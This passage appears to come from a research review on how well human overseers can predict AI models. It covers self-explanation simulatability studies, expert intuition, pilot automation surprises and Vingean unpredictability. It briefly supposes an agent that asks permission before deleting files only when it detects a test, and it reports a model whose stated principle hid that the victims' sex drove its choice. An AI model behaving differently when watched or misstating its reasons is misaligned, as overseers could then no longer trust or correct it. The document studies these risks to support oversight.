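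With 700 predictions in each phase, this gain amounts to about 14 more correct answers. Hong and Roth warn that the study was too small to measure small effects reliably, so the true gain could be zero or several times larger.

Participants' average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 on a 5-point scale, about 65% of the distance to the top, whereas accuracy rose by only 5% of the distance to a perfect score. Part of the rise in confidence may come from seeing the questions a second time. A control group that answered twice without explanations would show how much.

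How well people did depended far more on the type of follow-up question than on whether they had an explanation.

| How the follow-up differed | Accuracy without explanation | Accuracy with explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Changed a quantity, such as "all" to "some" | 82% | 84% |
| Added relevant facts | 76% | 82% |
| Replaced a key term, such as "car" with "sports car" | 76% | 80% |
| New question written by Llama-3.3 | 58% | 58% |
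| New question written by GPT-3.5 | 56% | 54% |
| New question written by GPT-4 | 46% | 47% |
| Reversed an assumption | 36% | 40% |

People scored 36%, worse than chance, when predicting GPT-4's answers to questions that reversed an assumption, such as whether the president of France would visit Berlin if France had a president and no king. They seem to have had a wrong idea of how GPT-4 handles such hypotheticals, and its explanations did little to correct it.

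### When a persuasive explanation misled people

Participants also wrote down how they made each prediction. Explanations helped most when they included a criterion that GPT-4 also applied to the follow-up question. For example, one explanation mentioned a program that gives eligible students free or cheap school lunches, and a participant used this to predict GPT-4's answer about how many students are guaranteed lunch.

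Some explanations made people abandon a correct prediction. One explanation compared mail carriers with people in more dangerous jobs, and a participant concluded that GPT-4 would judge police officers' work to be dangerous. Hong and Roth give this as an example of a plausible detail that did not determine GPT-4's next answer. The participant reasoned sensibly but wrongly assumed that GPT-4 would use the comparison in the same way.

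Other explanations left people unsure what to predict. According to one, something was possible "if all conditions align", and the follow-up question changed one of the conditions. A participant wrote that they could not tell whether the robot would still think a dealer could buy a Boeing 737-800. That uncertainty was appropriate, and an overseer who noticed it could have run the model to find out, whereas the participant misled by the mail-carrier explanation had no such warning.

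### Even correct explanations help only some people

People may have gained little in Hong and Roth's experiment because GPT-4's explanations were inaccurate, or because people could not make good use of accurate ones. Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026) separated these possibilities in *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* by using a simulated AI whose rule they knew exactly. The 200 participants each saw a series of wavy lines and predicted whether the AI would put each line in class A or class B. The AI classified a line by whether one short stretch of it contained a peak or a valley. The rest of the line had random peaks and valleys of similar size, so participants needed the explanation, a highlighted region, to know where to look.

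The researchers varied how much of the highlighted region overlapped the stretch that mattered. Participants made 20 practice predictions with feedback, then 20 test predictions without it.

| Overlap with the correct region | Average accuracy | People who named the right pattern |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 69.0% | 14 of 51 |
| 85% | 62.5% | 17 of 51 |
| 70% | 54.4% | 4 of 50 |
| 55% | 52.5% | 2 of 48 |

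Guessing would give a score of 50%. With fully correct explanations, some people predicted very well and others stayed near chance, even though the rule was simple. At 70% overlap or less, nobody scored above 75%. The difference in scores between 85% and 100% overlap was too uncertain to show whether slightly inaccurate explanations make predictions worse.

An inaccurate explanation can therefore be almost useless for prediction, but even an accurate one helps only some people. More practice might have helped the rest, since participants typically spent only about 12 minutes on the experiment. Some participants who predicted well named the wrong pattern when Baer and colleagues asked which one the AI was using.

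Participants' ratings of the explanations, including how well they felt they understood, tracked their prediction accuracy only when the explanations were fully correct. Overseers usually can't check whether an explanation is correct, so they can't tell whether feeling that they understand means they can predict the model.

### How much predictor models gain

The evidence is more favorable when language models make the predictions. Mayne and colleagues tested self-explanations from 18 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. They used 7,000 pairs of cases from seven datasets on subjects such as heart disease, income, employees leaving their jobs and moral dilemmas. The cases in a pair usually differed in only one or two features, so two patients might be the same except for age and blood pressure.

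Each model answered the first case and explained its answer. Five predictor models then guessed its answer to the second case, first without the explanation and then with it. For GPT-5.2, the explanations raised the predictors' average accuracy from 72.5% to 82.1%, an NSG of about 35%. Across the 18 models, the NSG ranged from 11% for the smallest Qwen 3 model to 37% for Gemma 3 4B, also a small model. Very weak models gave the least useful explanations, but beyond a modest level of ability, larger models' explanations were not consistently more useful.

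The usefulness of explanations varied more by subject than by model. The average NSG was 43% for diabetes and 6% for moral dilemmas. Gemma 3 12B had an NSG of −30% on the moral dilemmas, which means predictors did worse with its explanations than without them. An overseer who has found a model's medical explanations reliable therefore has little reason to trust its explanations of moral choices.

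How much an explanation helps also depends on its form. In *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally*, Hong and Roth had a predictor model guess how three small models would answer questions about a passage. Step-by-step reasoning written before the answer raised exact matches by 18 to 24 points, while explanations written after the answer raised them by only 3 to 4. Quoting the sentence that most influenced the model's answer added 10 to 17 points, whereas having another model rewrite the same kind of evidence as fluent prose added only about 2. But Mayne and colleagues found that Qwen models' reasoning was less useful for prediction than the explanations the models wrote for users. The reasoning was about five times as long, which may have made the important parts harder to find.

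### Explanations that misled every predictor

Mayne and colleagues call an explanation highly misleading if all five predictors guessed wrong after reading it. Depending on the model, 5% to 15% of explanations met this definition, with leading models at about 7%. Some of these cases may have been hard to predict with or without the explanation, because the definition doesn't require that the explanation changed anyone's guess.

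In one dilemma, a car would kill four men if it continued straight and four women if it swerved. GPT-5.2 chose to continue, explaining that the numbers were equal and that it followed a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and the women, GPT-5.2 chose to swerve, so the men died in both versions. A reader who relied on the stated principle would have predicted the second choice wrongly and missed that the sex of the victims mattered. Claude Opus 4.5 behaved similarly.

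Adding more readers may not catch such cases. With GPT-5.2's explanations, the five predictors were each wrong about 18% of the time on average. All five were wrong together in 7.7% of cases, compared with about 0.02% (0.18⁵) if their errors were independent. Overseers who all read the same explanation could also make the same mistake.

Some of the errors occur because a model's answers vary randomly between runs. Mayne and colleagues ran two models repeatedly and calculated the score of an ideal predictor that always named the model's most likely answer. This predictor would reach an NSG of 78% for Qwen3-32B and 91% for Gemma 3 27B, while the real predictors reached 36% and 35%. Most of the shortfall therefore came from explanations that left out or misstated what mattered, or from predictors that failed to use them well.

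### Does a model know why it answered?

A self-explanation could help even if the model has no special knowledge of itself, because any sensible account of a case may help a predictor. Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues argue in *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) that models lack access to the processes that generate their outputs. On this view, a model writes an explanation the same way it writes any other text and is not reporting what happened inside the model.

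Mayne and colleagues replaced each self-explanation with one from a model in another family that had given the same answer. Self-explanations helped predictors more for all five families, by 1.7 to 4.3 points of NSG. In one example, GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 both predicted that an employee would soon leave. GPT-5.2 emphasized the employee's short time at the company, while Claude gave several reasons, including low pay and an entry-level job. The predictors then had to guess the model's answer for a second employee, who had more education and had been at the company longer. All five guessed correctly from the model's own explanation and wrongly from the other model's.

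This is evidence that self-explanations contain some information about the particular model. But the advantage is small, since explanations from the other families gave an NSG of 28% to 33%, about nine-tenths of what the models' own explanations achieved. Hong and Roth later found a similar pattern. Llama's reasoning raised exact matches by 24 points for Llama and by 18 points on average for the other two models. Most of the benefit seems to come from information about the task, which any capable model could supply.

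The advantage also doesn't prove that models can observe their own processing. Training that linked short employment with leaving could lead a model both to give a lot of weight to time at the company and to mention it in explanations. The model's explanations would then match its behavior better than another model's would, without any introspection. An overseer who only wants to predict the model would have reason to prefer its own explanations either way.

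### Predictor models that ignore the explanation

Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026), in *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, warn that a predictor model can score well without using the explanation, by doing the task itself. In one test, they gave the predictor only the task and the names of the possible answers, with no examples of the other model's behavior. It still correctly predicted more than 70% of that model's answers on several datasets, even though the model had answered half the test cases wrong. Always giving the correct answer would score 50%, so the predictor must have made many of the same mistakes as the model.

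Adding explanations usually changed the predictions only slightly, and the quality of an explanation could make no difference. For a model that sorted biographies by profession, one explanation linked "dentist" to teeth and dental degrees, and another linked it to professors and scholarship. Predictors scored the same on average with both. The researchers also hid the names of the professions behind labels such as "Class_1", so that predictors could not simply sort the biographies themselves. The best explanations were then the ones that revealed which profession each label stood for.

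These results don't account for the gains that Mayne and colleagues found, since a predictor that ignored the explanations would have had an NSG of zero. But the results show that a low NSG can mean either that the explanation was uninformative or that the predictor didn't use it. They also show that a predictor model can start with an advantage over a person if it has learned to make the same mistakes as the model it is predicting.

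### From predictor models to human overseers

The NSG of 5% for people and the 11% to 37% for predictor models are not directly comparable. The questions that Hong and Roth's participants answered about GPT-4 sometimes changed the situation completely, while the predictors in the larger study compared nearly identical records and predicted the behavior of newer models. The difference between the figures could come from the predictors, the questions or the models that wrote the explanations.

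Hong and Roth's first study allows a closer comparison, because they also gave the task to two predictor models. Explanations raised the weaker model's accuracy by about 30 points on average and the stronger one's by about 15, compared with 2 points for people. This comparison isn't exact either, because the predictor models could decline to guess, and part of their gain may come from guessing more often once they had an explanation. A predictor model was also a poor guide to what a person would predict. On the questions that people also answered, it made the same guess as they did only about 60% of the time, when random guessing would give 50%.

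*Do Models Explain Themselves?* reports better agreement between GPT-4 and people, almost as high as the agreement among people, but the task was to judge what an explanation logically implied. Predictor models may be reasonable substitutes for people in interpreting an explanation, but not in predicting another model's behavior.

Explanations may also correct errors that predictor models make but people don't. Without explanations, the predictor models used by Mayne and colleagues often wrongly predicted that a model would change its answer, and explanations cut this error by about a third to a half. Hong and Roth's human participants often assumed that GPT-4 would repeat its first answer. An explanation that mainly shows that a change to the input won't affect the answer would help those predictor models a lot, but would add little for a person who already expects the answer to stay the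 same.

The model results show that self-explanations contain usable information about other cases. People might learn to extract more of it than Hong and Roth's volunteers did. Until they can, the main risk is that explanations raise overseers' confidence much more than their accuracy. The illusion of explanatory depth would make this hard for overseers to notice. Herrewijnen and colleagues cite two studies from 2026 in which people often found models' explanations persuasive even when the models were wrong.

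Explanations could greatly increase the number of wrong predictions that go unchecked. Suppose an overseer lets an agent act without further checks whenever they feel sure what it will do, and explanations raise the share of such cases from 40% to 90%. With the accuracies from Hong and Roth's study, and if confidence is unrelated to accuracy, unchecked wrong predictions would more than double, from about 15 per 100 cases to about 33, even though the overseer would be slightly better at predicting the agent.

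Overseers may be able to reduce this risk by writing down their own prediction before they read an explanation. In a later experiment by Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues, participants estimated every apartment's price themselves before they saw the model. Those who could see the model's weights were better at correcting its mistakes than their counterparts in the earlier experiments. The researchers suggest that estimating first may have given people a chance to notice unusual apartments.

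Overseers can also test the explanation by using it to predict the model's answer in a changed case and then running the model on that case. In the Casablanca example, a single question about pork belly would have shown that GPT-4 did not apply its stated reason consistently. A correct prediction would be weaker evidence than a failed one, since the model might have given the same answer for a different reason. The most useful cases are therefore those in which the stated reason and the overseer's other guesses about the model predict different answers.

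## Whether experience and training make people better predictors

An overseer might get better at predicting a model by repeatedly comparing their predictions with what it does, even if the model's explanations are little help. People who do the same job for years often learn to predict what will happen, but in some jobs they only become more confident. Psychologists have learned a good deal about why experience improves prediction in some jobs and not in others.

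### Experienced judges and simple formulas

In 1954 the psychologist Paul Meehl reviewed about 20 studies that compared predictions made by people, mostly clinical psychologists, with predictions from simple statistical formulas. The predicted outcomes ranged from academic success to violent behavior. *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (Kahneman and Klein, 2009) reports that the formulas were more accurate in almost every case, even though they used only part of the information the clinicians had. In 2000, Grove and colleagues published a meta-analysis of 136 such studies. The formulas did better in 63, people did better in 8, and the other 65 showed no difference.

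Formulas predict better than people partly because people are inconsistent. In a 1970 study by Goldberg, 29 clinicians used personality test scores to judge whether patients were psychotic or neurotic. Goldberg worked out how much weight each clinician gave to each of the test's 11 scales, and used those weights in a formula to judge new cases. The formulas were almost always more accurate than the clinicians they were based on. Each formula was derived only from the clinician's own judgments, but it applied the same weights every time, whereas people often reach different conclusions when they see the same case twice. An overseer may likewise make different predictions after reading the same agent transcript twice.

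These studies don't show whether experience helps, because an experienced clinician could be worse than a formula and still better than a beginner. Philip Tetlock's study of political forecasting, published in 2005, found that highly educated and experienced experts were no better at long-term forecasts than untrained people who read newspapers. Kahneman and Klein blame the task rather than the experts, since large historical developments may be too complex for anyone to forecast.

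### When intuition is reliable

Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein expected to disagree about expert intuition but found that they agreed about when to trust it. As a young psychologist in the Israeli army, Kahneman had interviewed candidates for officer training and felt sure of how well each would do. Reports from the training school showed that his predictions were almost worthless, but his feeling of certainty persisted. Klein, by contrast, had studied fire commanders who made good decisions quickly, without comparing options.

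"Conditions for Intuitive Expertise" (Kahneman and Klein, 2009) concludes that people develop reliable intuition only under two conditions. The situation must contain regular cues, meaning signs with a stable relationship to what happens next, and people must get enough practice, with quick and clear feedback, to learn those cues. A burning building usually shows some sign that it is about to collapse, and a fire commander soon finds out whether a warning was right. Someone predicting the price of a single stock has no such cues, because the price would already reflect any public information that could predict it.

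People can learn from imperfect cues. Poker players, for example, can learn to recognize good bets without knowing which card will come next. People may also use cues they cannot describe. Nurses in a neonatal intensive care unit could detect dangerous infections before blood tests did, but at first could not explain how. Researchers interviewed them about particular cases and identified the signs they were using, some of which were not yet in the medical literature. Another team then used the signs to train new nurses. Organizations could try interviewing overseers who have unusually good records of predicting an agent, then training others to use the same cues.

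People can also learn the wrong lesson from experience. Kahneman and Klein describe an early 20th-century physician who often had a hunch that a patient was about to develop typhoid. The physician checked by feeling the patient's tongue, without washing their hands between patients. The hunches came true because the physician was spreading the disease. The psychologist Robin Hogarth calls settings with such misleading feedback "wicked environments".

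Even experts are usually good at only some parts of their job, which Kahneman and Klein call fractionated expertise. Auditors may be skilled at checking accounts but much worse at spotting fraud, and weather forecasters predict rain better than hail. People find it hard to tell where their own skill ends, and their confidence is not a reliable guide. An engineer who can usually tell whether a coding agent will pass a test may therefore feel just as confident, with much less reason, about predicting whether it will ask before deleting a file.

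### What a short course in forecasting can do

If overseers mainly make general errors of judgment, such as overconfidence, a general course in forecasting might help them. *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament* (Mellers, Ungar and colleagues, 2014) tested such a course over two years and 199 questions about world events. In the first year, the researchers randomly assigned about 1,600 volunteers to groups that differed in training and in whether people worked alone. One group took a probability course of about 45 minutes, which taught them to start with how often similar events had happened, average several estimates, and watch for overconfidence.

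The researchers measured accuracy with the Brier score. For a yes-or-no question, this is

(p − x)² + ((1 − p) − (1 − x))²

where p is the forecast probability of the event and x is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. A perfect forecast scores 0, and a forecast of 50% always scores 0.5. Someone who gives an event a 90% chance scores 0.02 if it happens and 1.62 if it doesn't. The table gives average scores for people who worked alone.

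| When people made the forecast | Year 1, no training | Year 1, probability training | Year 2, no training | Year 2, probability training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First week of a question | 0.44 | 0.40 | 0.46 | 0.42 |
| Middle two weeks | 0.40 | 0.36 | 0.39 | 0.36 |
| Last week | 0.31 | 0.29 | 0.26 | 0.24 |

Training lowered these scores by 6% to 10%. On a yes-or-no question, a 10% drop, from 0.40 to 0.36, is equivalent to raising the probability assigned to the correct outcome from about 55% to about 58%. This is a small improvement, but a large one for 45 minutes of training.

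Selecting good forecasters made more difference than training. The researchers took the best 2% from the first year, whom they called superforecasters, and put them in teams. In the middle weeks of the second year, these teams scored 0.19, compared with 0.28 for people in ordinary teams who had taken the course. Superforecasters also worked much harder, making nearly eight predictions per question, while most people made one or two. *The Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (2015), an analysis of 743 participants in the tournament, found that people's skill was surprisingly consistent over time. Cognitive ability, political knowledge and open-mindedness all predicted accuracy.

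It is less clear that training made people more skilled. *Rethinking the Role of Teams and Training in Geopolitical Forecasting* reanalyzed the tournament data with a statistical model of forecasters' underlying ability. When the analysis controlled for other variables, the effects of training and teamwork shrank, largely disappeared or in some cases reversed. Controlling for something the training changed, such as how carefully people chose their questions, can hide a real benefit. The random assignment is good evidence that the course improved people's scores, but the reanalysis does not establish whether they scored higher because they became better at judging events.

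Overseers could use most of what the course taught. For example, an overseer can look up how often an agent has finished similar tasks before predicting whether it will finish a new one. But a course in probability doesn't teach overseers how a particular system behaves, and pilots' experience with cockpit automation shows how hard that can be to learn.

### Trained pilots and cockpit automation

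Airline pilots have supervised complex automation for decades. A flight management system can fly most of a route by itself, using modes that determine what it controls and what target it aims for, such as an altitude or rate of climb. Boeing researchers quoted in the magazine AeroSafety World (2008) estimated that a typical airliner may have about 25 modes for thrust, direction and vertical movement. They also found that some pilots misunderstood where the vertical navigation modes get their target altitudes.

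Sarter and Woods (1993), in *Cognitive Engineering in Aerospace Application*, had 20 airline pilots fly a one-hour trip from Los Angeles to San Francisco in a Boeing 737-300 simulator. Fourteen had flown aircraft with this kind of cockpit for about 1,000 hours on average, and the other six were finishing their training for it. To reveal gaps in the pilots' understanding, the researchers changed the route, introduced failures and, in quiet moments, asked them what the system would do next.

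Fewer than six of the 20 pilots had any trouble with routine tasks such as changing the route. They did much worse when they had to anticipate what the system would do in unusual situations.

| Situation | What pilots needed to know | Pilots who knew |
|---|---|---|
| Abandoning a takeoff at 40 knots | The automatic throttle will push the levers forward again unless the pilot disconnects it | 4 of 20 |
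| Normal takeoff | Which two main mode indications will appear | 5 of 20 |
| Approach to landing | The altitude at which the mode for abandoning a landing becomes available | 5 of 20 |
| Leaving the automatic approach mode | All three ways to do it | 3 of 20 |

One of the four pilots who said they would disconnect the throttle thought it was just standard procedure and did not know why it mattered. The pilots only described what they would do in an abandoned takeoff. If they had carried it out, some might have noticed the levers moving and reacted in time. However, the researchers did simulate a failure during the descent, in which the aircraft lost the radio signal that guides it down to the runway and the related indicators disappeared from the display. Some pilots took several minutes to notice, although they were looking directly at the display.

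The experienced pilots did much better than the new ones on only three tasks. All six new pilots failed to say what the system would do if they set too steep a climb, compared with five of the 14 experienced pilots. Experienced pilots were also less likely to enter a new target and then forget to turn on the mode that would use it. Yet despite 1,000 hours of experience, most of them did not know how the system would behave in an abandoned takeoff. With such small groups, the study could have missed moderate benefits of experience.

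Modes caused trouble partly because the system can change them by itself, such as when the aircraft reaches a target altitude or needs protection from an unsafe setting. In earlier field research by Sarter and Woods, pilots reported that these changes surprised them. To anticipate a change, a pilot has to know the current mode, its target and the conditions that will end it, and this information is spread over several displays.

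Sarter and Woods also explain why experience did not correct the pilots' misunderstandings. Pilots soon learn a few methods that work on ordinary flights, and the situations that would expose a mistaken belief are rare. When one does occur, the displays may not show what the automation did clearly enough for the pilot to learn from it. Some pilots could recite a fact about the system but failed to use it when they needed it. The researchers recommended that even experienced pilots keep practicing unusual situations in simulators.

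People can sometimes recover from a problem without understanding it. *Beyond Automation Surprises* (Nikolic and Sarter, 2005), a later simulator study, found that pilots generally completed the flight successfully despite disturbances to their flight path, though they rarely had the knowledge or time to work out the cause. An overseer may similarly be able to stop an agent and restore the files it changed without knowing why it changed them, but this doesn't help the overseer predict the next incident.

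Overseers of AI agents have some advantages over these pilots, since they can often pause the system and read a record of what it did. But pilots can study the rules a flight management system follows, because engineers wrote them, while no one can give an overseer a complete list of the rules a language model follows.

### Learning to predict a model from feedback

In an experiment with a real AI model, people quickly got better at predicting its answers once they could see whether their predictions were right. *Do Explanations make VQA Models more Predictable to a Human?* (Chandrasekaran, Prabhu and colleagues, 2018) used a model that answers questions about images. The model had some noticeable habits. For instance, it might name the main color in the whole picture when asked about the color of a small object.

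Each of the 280 participants saw one question, such as "What room is this?", paired with 100 different images. Some predicted whether the model would answer correctly, and others predicted its exact answer. The first 50 images were for practice, and the last 50 were the test. Participants in the feedback groups found out after each practice prediction whether the model had been right or what it had answered. Nobody received feedback during the test.

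| What people predicted | Without feedback | With feedback | Simple strategy for comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether the model would be right | 62.7% | 75.8% | 58.3% (always predict "right") |
| The model's exact answer | 21.3% | 51.1% | 31.4% (always predict its most common answer to that question) |

About a third of the improvement on exact answers could have come from learning the model's most common answer to a question, such as "no" to "Is it raining?" The rest must have come from more detailed knowledge of the model. For example, participants learned that it answered "What time is it?" with words such as "daytime" instead of a clock time, and that it based its answers on visible patterns in the image.

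It is harder to tell what people learned about the model's mistakes. Each participant saw only one question, so they could improve simply by noticing whether the model usually got it right and predicting that result every time. The researchers did not report how accurate this strategy would have been for each question.

Explanations made no significant difference, with or without feedback. Chandrasekaran and colleagues tested three kinds of explanation. One showed how confident the model was in its top five answers, and the other two highlighted the parts of the image that had influenced it. When the researchers tried the task themselves, they found it easy to see patterns in the explanations that weren't there. People can correct such a mistake when they get feedback on a prediction, but seeing another explanation may reinforce it.

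But in the experiment by Baer and colleagues with wavy lines, some people stayed near chance even after practicing with feedback. The image model's habits were probably easier to notice because they showed up in ordinary words and pictures.

### Choosing what to teach

People might learn faster if someone chose the practice cases for them. *Teaching Humans When To Defer to a Classifier via Exemplars* (Mozannar et al., 2021) describes a short training phase for people about to work with an AI system, meant to teach them when to rely on the system and when to trust their own judgment.

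The method relies on the theory that people learn from examples by making exceptions to a general rule. For instance, a person who starts out always trusting the AI and then sees it fail on a practice case will stop trusting it on similar cases but keep trusting it on others. An algorithm can use this theory to choose examples that correct the most important mistakes.

About half of the people who took the training correctly worked out where the AI tended to be wrong, and their performance improved as a result. This is encouraging for a brief course, but an organization that trained its overseers this way would still need to test them afterward to find out who had learned the pattern. The trainers also need examples of the AI's errors, so they can't prepare overseers for a kind of failure that nobody has found.

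People can also learn from a system that is much better than they are. AlphaZero, a chess program that learned by playing against itself, became stronger than any human player. *Concept Discovery and Transfer in AlphaZero* (2023) examined the program's internals for concepts that might be new to people, and illustrated each one with chess positions and their solutions. In the published version, Schut, Tomasev and colleagues (2025) report that four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, each did better at solving such positions after studying examples than before.

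Schut and colleagues call the study preliminary, and it had no comparison group, so the grandmasters might have improved partly because they got used to this kind of puzzle. They were also among the best chess players in the world and could connect the new ideas to a huge number of patterns they already knew. Kahneman and Klein note that weaker players can often see that a champion's idea is right once someone leads them through it, even if they could never have found it themselves. An overseer might likewise understand an agent's unusual strategy after seeing examples but fail to anticipate it in a new case.

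### When an update makes experience misleading

What an overseer learns about one version of a system may be wrong for the next. *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* (2019) gives the example of a doctor who has worked with an AI adviser for a year and learned to trust its advice on elderly patients. If an update makes the system more accurate overall but less accurate for those patients, relying on that experience leads the doctor to make errors.

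Suppose the original system is right for 95% of elderly patients and 75% of younger ones. The doctor accepts its advice for elderly patients and checks its advice for younger ones. With 1,000 patients, half of them elderly, 25 wrong recommendations go unchecked. After an update, the system is right for 88% of elderly patients and 92% of younger ones, so its overall accuracy has risen from 85% to 90%. But if the doctor still checks only the advice for younger patients, 60 wrong recommendations now go unchecked.

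Developers can reduce this problem by penalizing new errors during training, so that the updated model is less likely to fail where users have learned to trust it. This usually makes the model less accurate. Martinez, Gal and colleagues (2020), in *Personalization in Human-AI Teams*, explain that the loss grows the more a developer forces the new model to match the old one. They adapted the penalty to individual users, which improved the trade-off by around 20% on average and by much more for some people.

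An overseer usually has no say in how a developer trains a model, but they can keep a set of old cases and run each new version on them. The set should include the kinds of cases they no longer check, because an unexpected error there would do the most harm. Overall accuracy can rise while performance on those cases falls.

### Does overseeing AI give people a chance to learn?

In some ways, overseers have better opportunities to learn than people in most professions. A nurse sees only the patients who arrive and can't treat the same one twice to compare the results. An overseer can give an agent 100 old tasks, predict what it will do on each, and have the results the same day. They can also change one detail of a task and run it again to see the effect. Many of the cues are imperfect, since a model may give different answers to the same question, but poker players learn from imperfect cues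 too.

Experience helps most with behavior that is common and easy to check, such as whether an agent will pass a test or which file it will open first. Dangerous failures are harder to learn about because they are rare. Suppose an agent does something seriously wrong in one task out of 1,000. An overseer who reviews 50 tasks a day, 250 days a year, will encounter about 12 such failures a year and may not notice all of them. By comparison, participants in the image experiment saw the model make about 20 mistakes in a practice session of roughly five minutes.

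Trainers can collect failures from many users and show them to overseers together, much as flight simulators let pilots practice handling engine fires. But overseers who practice on a set in which half the cases are failures may come to expect failure far too often. They also need to know how rare failures are in real use, the kind of information the forecasting course taught people to start from.

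Replacing the model shortens the time an overseer has to learn. If the developer replaces this agent after six months, the overseer will have seen only about six serious failures before some of what they learned goes out of date. Some lessons will probably carry over, but the overseer can't know in advance which ones. Models from different developers can make the same mistakes, as they did on the hardest questions in medical genetics.

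Practice can also mislead an overseer if the model behaves differently in tests than in real use. For example, an agent might always ask permission before deleting files when it detects a test, but only sometimes ask otherwise. An overseer who trains on test cases would get consistent feedback and become confident in a prediction that is often wrong in real use. More practice of the same kind would make this worse. Records of real use are safer to learn from, unless the agent also behaves differently when it detects that someone is recording it.

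Overseers can create misleading feedback, much as the typhoid physician did. An overseer who blocks every action they think will cause harm never finds out which of those actions would have been harmless, so their record will contain no false alarms, however poor their judgment is. They could correct this by sometimes running a blocked action in a protected copy of the system to see what would have happened.

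Feedback may also come too late. An overseer finds out within minutes whether an agent's code passes its tests, but a security flaw in the same code may not cause trouble for a year. Kahneman and Klein describe the same problem in finance and intelligence work, where people get plenty of feedback on short-term judgments and very little on long-term ones. Their justified confidence in their short-term judgments can make them overconfident about the long-term ones.

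### Familiar cases and new ones

In these studies, people improved mostly on cases that resembled the ones they had practiced on. In the image experiment, people were tested on new pictures but always with the same question, so the results don't show whether someone who had learned how the model answers "Is it raining?" could predict its answers about umbrellas. The pilots handled routine tasks well but often could not anticipate what the system would do in situations they rarely met.

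A single accuracy score can hide this difference. Suppose 95% of an agent's tasks are familiar and 5% are of a new kind. Training raises an overseer's accuracy on familiar tasks from 70% to 90% but lowers it on new ones from 50% to 30%, because the overseer now applies old patterns to tasks they don't fit. Overall accuracy still rises from 69% to 87%. To find out whether training helps with new situations, an experimenter would have to leave whole types of tasks out of the practice and score them separately.

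Good general habits can't make rare events foreseeable either. One question in the forecasting tournament was whether a clash involving government forces in the South or East China Sea would kill at least one civilian before the end of 2011. The best forecasters began at about 20%, based on how often such clashes had happened before, and lowered their estimates as the months passed. In December, a Chinese fisherman killed a South Korean coast guard officer. Trained teams scored 1.44 on this question, equivalent to giving the event a 15% chance. Untrained people working alone did better, scoring 1.31, equivalent to a 19% chance. The trained teams weren't necessarily wrong to think the event unlikely, since unlikely events sometimes happen. But an overseer who relies on past rates will be just as unprepared for an agent's first serious failure.

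Experience may still help people notice when a situation is new. Kahneman and Klein consider this one of the marks of real expertise, and give the example of physicians who realize that a patient's symptoms fit no familiar disease and look for another explanation. An overseer who knows an agent's habits well might notice when it acts out of character and pause it, even without being able to predict what it would have done next. The overseer would probably notice a strange action more easily than the absence of a usual one. The pilots who took minutes to notice their missing indicators had nothing new on the display to catch their attention, and neither would an overseer whose agent had stopped running its usual tests.

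## Predicting a system more capable than the overseer

Some AI systems already do parts of their work better than the people who oversee them. Even overseers with a good memory and plenty of practice may fail to predict what such a system will do, because they lack the ability to work out its next step.

The science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge met this problem when he tried to write about a character with greater-than-human intelligence. An author can say that a character is brilliant, but can't supply ideas that only a more brilliant person would have. Vinge recalled, in a passage quoted in *Vingean uncertainty*, that the editor John Campbell rejected one story about such a character with the words "you can't write this story. Neither can anyone else." In *Technological Singularity* (1993), Vinge wrote that other writers who tried to extrapolate from real technology had begun to feel "an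 opaque wall across the future".

### The argument from chess

The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky and other contributors to the reference website Arbital turned Vinge's observation into a general argument. Their usual example is Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997.

1. Anyone who could predict every move Deep Blue would make could play those moves themselves.
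2. Anyone who played those moves would play as well as Deep Blue.
3. Deep Blue's programmers could not play as well as Deep Blue.
4. Therefore, they could not predict every move it would make.

Arbital's *Vinge's Principle* limits the claim to predictions made "without machine aid". A person with a second copy of Deep Blue could find out the original's next move by running the copy, even if they were bad at chess.

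A better memory would remove this limit only if it also closed the gap in ability. Someone who could remember a million positions, but was no better at judging which ones were good, would still be a weaker player than Deep Blue. With enough memory and time, a person who knew the program could trace all its calculations in their head and predict every move. But they could then play as well as Deep Blue, so the third premise would no longer be true of them.

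### Forecasting the result without the moves

A weak player can still predict who will win. Under the Elo system, a player's expected score in a game, counting a win as 1 and a draw as 0.5, is

E = 1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400))

where D is the player's rating minus the opponent's. With a 400-point advantage, E = 1/1.1, or about 0.91. If there are no draws, the stronger player has about a 99.9% chance of winning more than half of a ten-game match. An observer can work this out from the two ratings without knowing how the pieces move. By contrast, an observer who could guess each of the stronger player's moves with 50% accuracy would have about a one-in-a-trillion chance of getting all 40 moves of a game right.

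In *Belief in Intelligence*, an essay on the site Read the Sequences, Yudkowsky imagines Kasparov playing a lesser grandmaster, "Mr. G". Yudkowsky can guess either player's next move only by looking for the best one, so the guess for a given position would be the same whoever was playing. The belief that Kasparov is the better player affects only Yudkowsky's prediction of the result.

*Vingean uncertainty* describes an imaginary program, RandomBlue, that picks each move at random according to the probabilities an observer assigns to Deep Blue's possible moves. The observer has the same expectations about each program's next move, but expects Deep Blue to beat a good player and RandomBlue to lose to one. An experiment that scored only predictions of single moves would miss what the observer knows about the likely outcome of the game.

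The observer should also react differently to surprises from the two programs. An unexpected move by Deep Blue is probably better than anything the observer had thought of, while an unexpected move by RandomBlue is probably a mistake. A surprising action by a real AI agent could be an improvement on what the overseer had thought of, a mistake, or a sign that the agent is not pursuing the goal the overseer had in mind.

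*Isn't it impossible to predict the behavior of a superintelligence?*, from If Anyone Builds It, applies the same reasoning to real AI systems. It argues that as systems get smarter, their actions will be harder to predict in detail, but it will be easier to predict that they will achieve their goals. However, the difficulty of predicting a player's moves depends on the gap in skill between the player and the observer, while the difficulty of predicting the result depends on the gap between the player and the opponent. A beginner who watches two equally strong grandmasters can predict neither. Similarly, if an agent is a much better mathematician than its overseer but is working on a problem at the limit of its ability, the overseer may not be able to predict either its steps or whether it will succeed.

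### What remains predictable

The argument only rules out predicting every move. An observer who predicted 95% of a champion's moves would miss about two in a 40-move game, and those two could easily decide it. A much weaker player can therefore still predict most of a stronger player's moves. As the philosopher Daniel Dennett points out in *True Believers* (1981), a typical chess position has many legal moves but perhaps only half a dozen worth considering, and sometimes only one.

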